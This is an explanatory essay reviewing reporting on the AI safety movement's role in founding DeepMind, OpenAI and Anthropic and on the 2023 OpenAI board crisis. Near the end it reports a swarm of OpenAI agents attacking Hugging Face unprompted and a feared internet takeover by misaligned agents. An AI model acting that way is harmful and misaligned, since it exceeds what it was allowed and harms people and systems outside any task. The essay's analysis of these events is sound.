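# Journalists' accounts of how the AI safety movement built the labs it feared

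## The AI safety movement and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, funders, writers and organisations that works to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many members come from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). The rationalists gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the website he created around 2009. EA, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, came to fund much AI safety work. Both communities' main worry about AI is existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or be permanently ruined. They expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any mental task a person can.

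DeepMind started in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. OpenAI followed in 2015, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. All three are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, reporters and authors have traced all three to people who feared AGI. The main accounts include Kevin Roose's 2023 article on Anthropic, coverage of the OpenAI board's attempt that year to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025).

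Three claims are easily confused in this reporting, and each needs different evidence. The claim of connection is that people, money and ideas from the movement were present in the labs. Investment records, introductions, staff lists and the founders' own words can establish this. The claim of cause is that without the movement the labs would not have existed, or would have come later. Testing it requires considering who else would have supplied the money, people and ideas, and when, given what was going on at the time. The claim of net harm is that the movement's overall effect was to make AI more dangerous or to bring the danger sooner. Testing this requires the same evidence as the claim of cause, and also weighing any speed-up against the safety research and public warning that the movement produced. It also requires considering who would have led the field without the movement, since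 they might have been more careful or less.

### DeepMind's first investors

The story usually begins with a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, which interested Shane Legg, a software engineer, in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Legg went back to university and wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject. In 2009, as a researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy. According to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME, the two men and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, founded DeepMind the next year to build AGI.

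Few people with money cared about AI in 2010. *Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, is the fullest newspaper account of what happened next. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, and Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to open with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor.

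Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), adds the view from inside the company. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. In Mallaby's account, as the blogger millicosm retells it in *Book Review* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's organisation ran, and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage that the LessWrong review *Book review: The Infinity Machine* (2026) quotes. Metz and colleagues had linked all three founders to Yudkowsky, but Mallaby's version makes the link much stronger for Legg than for Hassabis, who was the company's chief executive until August 2026 (Nolan,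 *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

DeepMind raised more money from people who shared the fear. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to the rationalist and EA communities, invested in 2011. Elon Musk later had lunch with Hassabis at his rocket company, SpaceX, and explained his plan to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not considered this, and soon bought a stake in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

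### Google's purchase and Musk's response

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network recognised common objects with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million, and Hinton responded by organising an auction. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and Microsoft dropped out twice. Hinton stopped the sale at $44 million, while the bids were still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

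Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But the largest companies were paying so much for researchers that he decided he had to sell. Facebook offered the founders more money, but Google accepted their two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014.

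Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself. In July 2015, at his birthday party in Napa Valley, he argued late into the night with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page looked forward to a world in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best won, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several researchers and Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator. OpenAI grew out of that dinner by the end of the year, and Musk and Altman meant it as a counterweight to Google. On 14 August, before OpenAI was founded, Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and then used what they learned to set up its rival.

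Fear and grievance are hard to separate in accounts of Musk's motives. According to Fortune (2026), Google's purchase of DeepMind scared him into starting a competitor. Metz and colleagues write that he was convinced Page was dead wrong about AI and angry at having lost DeepMind. They describe a "brain-stretching paradox" in which the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most eager to build it, because they believe only they can keep it safe. Suleyman told them that he saw no contradiction, because the technology would bring huge benefits and the task was to reduce its harms. Their 80 interviews are good evidence about motives, but weaker evidence about whether others would have built the same things without the worry.

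Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, recounts the same events from OpenAI's side, as an episode in the career of an ambitious start-up investor. Roose's 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, describes the influence of Yudkowsky's ideas on people who work in AI. Roose writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. He also makes a causal claim, that Google "owes some of its AI success to Yudkowsky", which he bases on the introduction to Thiel.

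Mallaby adds a distinction between founding a lab and starting a race. Hassabis wanted the best researchers in a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, with no competitor to hurry it. For people who held that view, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". Even inside Google, Hassabis kept looking for a way to keep control. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* recounts from Mallaby's book that he and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years without success.

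### Torres's argument that the doomers started the race

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, makes the boldest version of the claim that the AI safety movement caused the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Torres's argument appeared in Salon in June 2024 under the title *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. "Doomers" is a nickname for people who expect catastrophe from AGI.

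1. Yudkowsky and the communities around him popularised the idea of AGI. Torres points to LessWrong, to a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001, and to the Singularity Summit, which he co-founded with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2006.
2. People who feared AGI founded the labs. Legg called it his "number 1 risk for this century" a year after he helped to start DeepMind. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk and Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, have voiced similar fears.
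3. People who feared AGI also paid for the labs. Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger, backed DeepMind and later Anthropic.
4. These labs began the race to AGI and keep it going.
5. Without the Summit, DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did".
6. So without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race today.

Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to rationalists and effective altruists, comparing them to a man who drills a hole in a boat and demands to be made captain.

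The first three premises are claims about connections, and the reporting supports most of them. Some details are wrong, or at least disputed. Torres puts Thiel's investment at $1.85 million, while Metz and colleagues put it at $2.25 million. Torres also calls Amodei a member of the EA movement, a label Amodei rejects. The size of the investment doesn't affect the argument, but the label matters because the second premise depends on who counts as a doomer. If the word covers anyone who has said that AI might kill us all, then Altman and Musk qualify and the premise holds, but we no longer learn much from it about the rationalists and effective altruists whom Torres wants to hold responsible. If the word is defined more narrowly, several founders no longer qualify.

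The argument is weakest in the step from the fifth premise to the conclusion. "Or at least not when it did" leaves open that DeepMind might only have started later, and a later start for one company is very different from no race at all. Torres does hedge the conclusion, presenting it as something one could plausibly argue. The political lesson also needs a further premise, since people who helped create a danger can still be right about how large it is.

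Torres also explains that many of the doomers built what they feared because they thought someone would build AGI eventually, so it might as well be them. That belief contradicts the sixth step. If AGI was coming anyway, the builders have an excuse, but then the movement did not cause the race. Both sides' arguments therefore depend on what would have happened without the movement, and the excuse fails if there would have been no race.

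### Would the labs have come anyway?

Legg told TIME that he formed his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he took it seriously enough to go back and study the subject. Kurzweil was a popular, optimistic futurist. Legg had also worked for Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind was openly trying to build AGI by 2000. So he had at least two routes to the idea of AGI outside the AI safety movement.

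Yudkowsky probably should not be counted among the people who feared AI in 2000. That year he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with the aim, according to MIRI's own history, of "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The same history dates his change of mind to the following three years. Goertzel gives a slightly different account in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to talk the staff into stopping, or at least into thinking hard about safety, and also showed them a programming language he was designing for building AGI. On either account, Yudkowsky still hoped to build AGI himself. The stated topics of the 2001 mailing list included strategies to accelerate the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself. If Yudkowsky did set Legg on his path, he did so largely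 as a fellow enthusiast.

By 2010 he was afraid, and the introduction to Thiel is the best single piece of evidence that the movement brought about the labs it feared. But Hassabis had chosen Thiel as his investor long before the party and had spent a year preparing. He was so determined that he would probably have found another way to meet him. He had few alternatives to Thiel, though. According to millicosm's summary of Mallaby, raising money for such a company in London was close to hopeless. Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was clearly contrarian, according to the LessWrong review, which suggests that few other investors were looking for one like it.

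How much the introduction sped up the race depends heavily on whether DeepMind would have found another investor, as an invented example shows. In this example, DeepMind would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding one a year later without the introduction. It would then have started a year late, but the race would have been delayed by less, say half a year, because the rest of the field kept moving. In the other 20 per cent of cases, no investor appears, Google cannot buy DeepMind, Musk does not resent losing it, and the race starts four years late. The expected speed-up from the introduction is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.2 years, two thirds of which comes from the unlikely case. The estimate would be half a year if a second investor were certain to come forward, and four years if nobody but Thiel would have invested.

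Some evidence indicates which case is closer to the truth. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel had refused to put more into DeepMind by late 2012, partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. Other money was presumably arriving by then, so a delay of much more than two years is hard to believe, although Hassabis still found fundraising such a burden that he sold the company. The next investors were Tallinn, within a year, and Musk, about a year after that. Tallinn belonged to the movement, and Musk met Hassabis at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. If only Yudkowsky's introduction had been missing, Tallinn would be the obvious candidate for the second investor in the example. But without the whole movement, DeepMind would also have lost Tallinn and the Summit that brought its founders to San Francisco. The causal claim is therefore stronger for the movement as a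 whole than for Yudkowsky's introduction.

Hinton's result is evidence for the opposite view. He and his students achieved it in a university department, and the companies that bid the price up to $44 million wanted a commercial advantage. Fear of AGI motivated neither the paper nor the bidding. Large companies would have competed over neural networks in the 2010s with or without Yudkowsky, but they might not have set out to build AGI, which was DeepMind's stated purpose from the start and which most researchers then thought far-fetched. The movement may have hastened the deliberate pursuit of AGI, but much ordinary AI progress would have happened anyway.

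The chain of events leading to OpenAI is longer. Yudkowsky's introduction helped DeepMind get funding, Hassabis alarmed Musk, Google bought DeepMind, and Musk went looking for an alternative. At each step, something else could have led to the same result. Musk's quarrel with Page might have been enough even without DeepMind, since Google already employed Hinton. The movement's money didn't decide much either. A question on LessWrong, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to EA, but Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019. The LessWrong review interprets Mallaby as inclined to think a race was inevitable, but doubts that it was, because so much in the book suggests Musk and Altman started one for their own reasons.

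Altman has given Yudkowsky more credit than any reporter has. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Torres quotes the remark with approval but grants that Altman was partly trolling Yudkowsky, who spends his time condemning companies like OpenAI. The remark should still carry some weight as evidence, because Altman is a founder describing his own decision.

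Yudkowsky does not dispute the facts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a halt to the technology, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that MIRI had effects "that we now regard with ambivalence or regret". Their examples are the introduction of Hassabis and Legg to the pair's first major funder and the influence that Altman described. They admit to the introduction even though they have the most reason to play it down. They are more guarded about OpenAI, reporting only what Altman "once claimed".

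## Kevin Roose on Anthropic and its reasons for building AI it feared

Anthropic has closer ties to the AI safety movement than either DeepMind or OpenAI. Roose (2023) profiled the company in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*, published in the New York Times in July 2023, when Anthropic had 160 employees and had raised more than $1 billion. The company had invited him in a few months earlier, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage in a disturbing conversation. He spent weeks interviewing executives, talking to engineers and sitting in on product meetings while Anthropic prepared to release Claude 2, a new version of its chatbot.

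Roose expected to hear about polite chatbots that tutor students and help cure diseases, but the staff "were more interested in scaring me". One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep because he was so worried about AI. Another put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 20 per cent. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Anthropic had built a version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not release it then because employees worried about misuse.

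### Money, hires and family ties

Anthropic's rivals were most eager to gossip with Roose about its ties to effective altruism. Many of its early hires were effective altruists. Much of its first funding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and from Tallinn, who had already backed DeepMind. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the most famous effective altruist, invested more than $500 million in 2022, before FTX collapsed. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Moskovitz. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the foundation's senior staff, sat on Anthropic's board.

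Daniela Amodei and her brother, Dario, rejected the EA label but said they were sympathetic to some of the movement's ideas. This hardly weakens the claim that Anthropic is connected to the movement, because that claim rests on investments, marriages and board seats.

Anthropic's funding also gives some support to the claim that the AI safety movement caused it to be built. The company needed hundreds of millions of dollars for processors before it had anything to sell, and Bankman-Fried's investment was a large part of what it had raised by 2023. But Google and Salesforce had also invested by then, and Amazon and Google soon committed another $6 billion combined. The movement's money mattered most in the first two years, because once ChatGPT had shown that there was a market, an AI lab with this team could probably have found ordinary investors.

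Roose also explains how the movement supplied the labs with people. Effective altruists were among the first to worry about existential risk from AI, and they "beat the drum so loudly" that a number of young members trained as AI safety experts and took jobs making the technology less risky. As a result, he writes, every major lab has some trace of EA influence, and many have believers on their staff. "Some trace" is a modest claim, and the recruits he describes went to the labs to reduce the danger. Blaming them for faster progress would require evidence that they also did capabilities work or that their presence helped the labs in some other way.

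Two of Anthropic's founders describe people who came to fear AI after they began working on it. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that many people arrived sceptical of the long-term dangers and became worried when they saw how fast the company's own models were improving. Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), recalls that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research, and that he came to see the risks later. Both men have an interest in presenting the company's worry as a response to evidence. If they are right, part of Anthropic's leadership would have been working on AI even without the AI safety movement.

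### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei led the OpenAI teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, programs that learned to write by analysing enormous amounts of text. Daniela Amodei oversaw policy and safety at OpenAI. Dario objected that the 2019 deal with Microsoft was turning OpenAI into a commercial company. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, years before the board's own attempt in 2023. They failed, and about 15 engineers and scientists left to start Anthropic in 2021.

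Roose gives the founders' version, in which a group of employees grew worried that OpenAI was becoming too commercial and left with a "vision" of training models with safety at the forefront. His article does not mention the attempt to remove Altman, which became public five months later in the history by Metz and colleagues.

The founders first considered doing safety research on other companies' models. Several of them had worked on scaling laws, which predict how capable a model will be from the data and processing power used to train it, and they feared that ever larger models would soon reach a dangerous tipping point. They became convinced that the best safety research required powerful models of their own, so Anthropic became a frontier lab. By 2023, a leaked fund-raising document suggested that it wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the strongest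 then available.

### Amodei's three arguments

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that he appreciated Anthropic's commitment to safety but worried that commercial pressure would push it to release bigger and more dangerous models. He said that a developer who truly believes language models carry existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Roose took this and similar criticism to Dario Amodei, who offered three arguments for continuing to build them.

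One argument is that the dangers of the most capable models show up only in those models, so people who want to study them must build them. They must also sell the models, because otherwise the ones the public uses will not be the safe ones. Liang's objection applies here, since building a dangerous model to study it creates the danger. Researchers could also study a model without owning it. The founders had considered working on other companies' models, and a rival or a government could in principle let outside researchers in. Nobody was obliged to do so in 2021, which makes the founders' choice understandable, but the argument supports building only as long as that remains true.

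Amodei's technical argument is that "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled". His example was Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic gives a model a written list of principles and has a second model check how well it follows them and correct it. The method works only if the model understands language well enough to recognise that it has broken a rule, and the same understanding makes it more powerful. So some remedies come with some of the danger. But this doesn't show that the remedies will arrive in time or improve as fast as the danger grows. Roose admitted that he had "no clue" whether the method worked. When he tried Claude, he found it about as good as its rivals, with slightly stronger guardrails.

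The moral argument is the most important for the question of whether the movement did harm, because it concerns what would happen without people like Amodei. He asked Roose to imagine that everyone of good conscience refused to build AI. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not conscientious people take part.
2. If conscientious people all refuse, only people who ignore the danger will build it.
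3. The outcome will be safer if some of the builders are conscientious.
4. So conscientious people should help to build it.

Roose found this argument less convincing than the other two. It reminded him of the claim that the answer to bad guys with weapons is good guys with weapons, which he had rejected elsewhere. It also depends on Anthropic's motives staying pure as competition intensifies, even when safety begins to weaken the company's competitive position. Anthropic's founders believed that OpenAI had drifted from its mission in the same way.

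The third premise has another weakness, because a careful lab changes what the others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless labs alone would bring a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A careful lab then joins them, with a one in three chance of reaching AGI first and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. If its rivals don't change, the total risk falls to ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 20, or about 17 per cent. But if the added competition makes them hurry and pushes their risk above 25 per cent, the total risk is higher than it was without the careful lab. That threshold is lower if Roose's doubt about motives is justified. If competition also lowers the careful lab's standards, so that its own risk is 15 per cent, the threshold for its rivals falls to 22.5 per cent.

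Anthropic's answer is that its rivals will become more careful. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told Roose that he hoped for "a safety race" in which companies competed to have the safest model. Three years later Amodei said that when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he believes that the good effect is larger. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, which isn't enough to show how large either effect is.

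Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 was a small real-world test of the third argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Google rushed out a chatbot in response. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, which is the result we would expect from Amodei's first premise. It also did not persuade OpenAI to wait, although OpenAI could hardly have followed an example set in private.

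### Why Roose came away reassured

Mann was the least worried person Roose met at the company, but Roose gradually found many of Mann's colleagues shared his optimism. They worried obsessively about alignment, the effort to make AI systems obey human values, but they thought it could be solved. Roose thought there might have been less election interference and extremism online if the founders of the previous decade's technology companies had been as preoccupied with what could go wrong. He ended by calling Anthropic's anxiety reassuring.

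Roose's conclusion compares Anthropic with a more careless company, but Liang had asked how building compares with stopping. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that somebody will build the technology anyway, which also underlies the argument Roose had found less convincing.

Roose's weeks inside Anthropic provide good evidence that the fear was sincere. So many employees would have struggled to fake it in long conversations, and some of what they told him was poor advertising for the company. But Anthropic chose to let him in, and he notes that its reputation for safety had helped its image and its influence with lawmakers. A visitor also meets employees who have stayed, not those who have left. Most importantly, nobody could yet observe how Anthropic would behave when caution became very expensive.

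### Resignations in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had much more money at stake. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. Roose's doubt had been about this kind of pressure. Dropping the pledge doesn't prove that the company's motives had become worse, since someone who sincerely believed the third argument would also be reluctant to promise to stop alone.

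Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year looking for a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). In September he left the industry and said on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan quotes his view that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he considered the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such technology.

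Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These statements are stronger evidence of sincerity than a visiting reporter could collect, because they embarrassed the company shortly before its share sale. Stanciuc concludes that the episode reveals a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody believes they can stop alone.

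Coxon's job illustrates a drawback of Anthropic's good reputation. He was looking for caution, but his work on pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, was capabilities work and helped the more cautious company build stronger models. Amodei says many recruits join because of the company's responsible practices, so Coxon is unlikely to be the only one.

However, insiders can give warnings that the public notices. More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), and senators from both American parties responded to the alarm. But Lichtenberg notes that more senior researchers had given much the same warning since 2023 to far smaller audiences, and attributes much of the difference to growing public anger about data centres.

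Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. His move is relevant to the research argument because METR studies frontier models without building any.

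Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further the next month. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he grants that staff have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He also rejects the moral argument, observing that each American company claims to be the only one that will use the technology morally. They can't all be right, and if several are partly right, the second premise fails, because one company could withdraw without leaving the technology to careless ones.

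Bengio offers a third option besides working for a frontier lab and giving up AI research. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He was also recruiting, and his appeal to lab employees to leave has a problem that Amodei anticipated in his thought experiment. If only the most safety-minded employees leave, the labs carry on with the rest. The advice works best if enough people leave to slow the companies down, or if those who leave achieve more outside.

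### Amodei's call to slow down

Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

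That step weakens the research argument, because if evaluators can have "employee-like access" to a company's models and training, some safety researchers no longer need their own lab, although somebody still has to build the models. The essay also qualifies the technical argument. Amodei wants to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", which means that prevention can fall behind the danger even if the two are linked.

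Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers that mattered. Studying them, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Roose in 2023, when he gave safety research as a main reason for building such models. He could reply that no lab can build the more informative models without first building the weaker ones. But then the early models mainly brought the dangerous ones closer, and the research argument becomes a promise about what Anthropic would do once it had built those.

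The plan fits the moral argument better, since coordination is a way out for people who believe they can't stop alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race. A limit that binds everyone could preserve the leader's lead, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. His stake in the plan doesn't make it a bad one, but it is a good reason for someone else to set and enforce the limit.

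In November Amodei wrote that he still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Liang had set a lower bar in 2023, saying that believing in the existential risk was reason enough to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's case for continuing to build now depends mostly on that assertion, because Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company has no plan for superintelligence.

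## How reporters explained the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI after failing to get its board to remove Sam Altman. The board did remove him on Friday 17 November 2023. A non-profit with a mission to build AGI for the benefit of humanity controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explains that the non-profit's directors were supposed to put that mission ahead of money, and that the charter let them halt work on AGI.

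Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the Georgetown University policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. In a statement quoted in The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, the only reason they gave was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

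Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, a major investor, offered him and Altman a new research division, and by Monday afternoon more than 95 per cent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two came back. Sutskever apologised and signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Effective altruism against commerce

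The board gave no details, so reporters looked elsewhere for an explanation, and many settled on effective altruism. *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, described a contest between people who trust markets to guide AI and people who trust ethics and reason. Its abstract calls OpenAI "a company formed on the principles of effective altruism". This overstates the link, since Musk and Altman founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

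Fortune compared the crisis with the collapse of FTX a year earlier. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, was more careful than his headline and admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who was already railing against a possible "EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

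Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for The Atlantic. They put less weight on effective altruism and more on ChatGPT, which had divided the company. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that the commercial staff saw 100 million users as a reason to launch more products. Colleagues who feared existential risk saw people using the chatbot in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and wanted to slow down. The leaders split as well, with Altman and Brockman on the commercial side and Sutskever increasingly on the other. Hao later developed this account in her book. But when Hendrix asked her whether anyone knew why the board had fired Altman, she said they had "absolutely no idea". The Atlantic's reporting is therefore good evidence that the company was divided, but much weaker evidence of what the four directors were thinking.

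Two executives had already denied that safety was the reason. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board had just hired as interim chief executive, wrote that it had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". Platformer reported both denials and still found the firing confusing. The denials were not conclusive, because both men were trying to calm rebelling employees, but they should have made reporters more cautious.

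### Three directors or two?

Reporters also disagreed about how many effective altruists were on the board. Semafor reported that three of the six directors had deep ties to the movement. Roberts wrote that "at least two" had ties, naming McCauley and Toner. Platformer named the same two, who had both worked in the movement. Semafor also counted D'Angelo, but at least one reader from the movement objected that he had no such ties.

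Firing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, so the effective altruists could not have done it alone, whether there were two of them or three. Two would have needed the votes of both Sutskever and D'Angelo, and three would still have needed Sutskever's. D'Angelo also kept his seat when Altman returned, which would be odd if the board had split between effective altruists and everyone else.

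Roberts was unsure whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. He repeated The Atlantic's stories that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy of an AI that does not meet its makers' objectives. These stories suggest that Sutskever took AGI very seriously, but they are not evidence that he was an effective altruist. Like Torres's "doomer", that label is little help in understanding the movement if it covers anyone who fears AGI. Employment is easier to check, and by that test two board members belonged to the movement.

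### Toner's account and the sworn testimony

Toner gave her side on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she disputed suggestions in some 2023 reports that a research breakthrough had alarmed the board, and said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, she said Altman could always explain away a single incident, but eventually all four directors who fired him decided they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

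Toner was defending her own decision. More evidence came out in spring 2026, when a jury heard Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

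These witnesses are less independent than they look. Sutskever said in his deposition that most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked her stories with the other people involved. But he had good reasons to play the memo down, since he had regretted his part in the firing within days and still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Even so, he maintained that he had believed what the memo said.

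The New Yorker's April 2026 report, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, supports the same account. It draws on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, and the two reporters discuss it in the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, internal memos by Sutskever and other senior figures alleged misleading statements and evasiveness, particularly about AI safety and governance. Sutskever's memo was also evidence at the trial, so the interviews add more to the account than the memos do.

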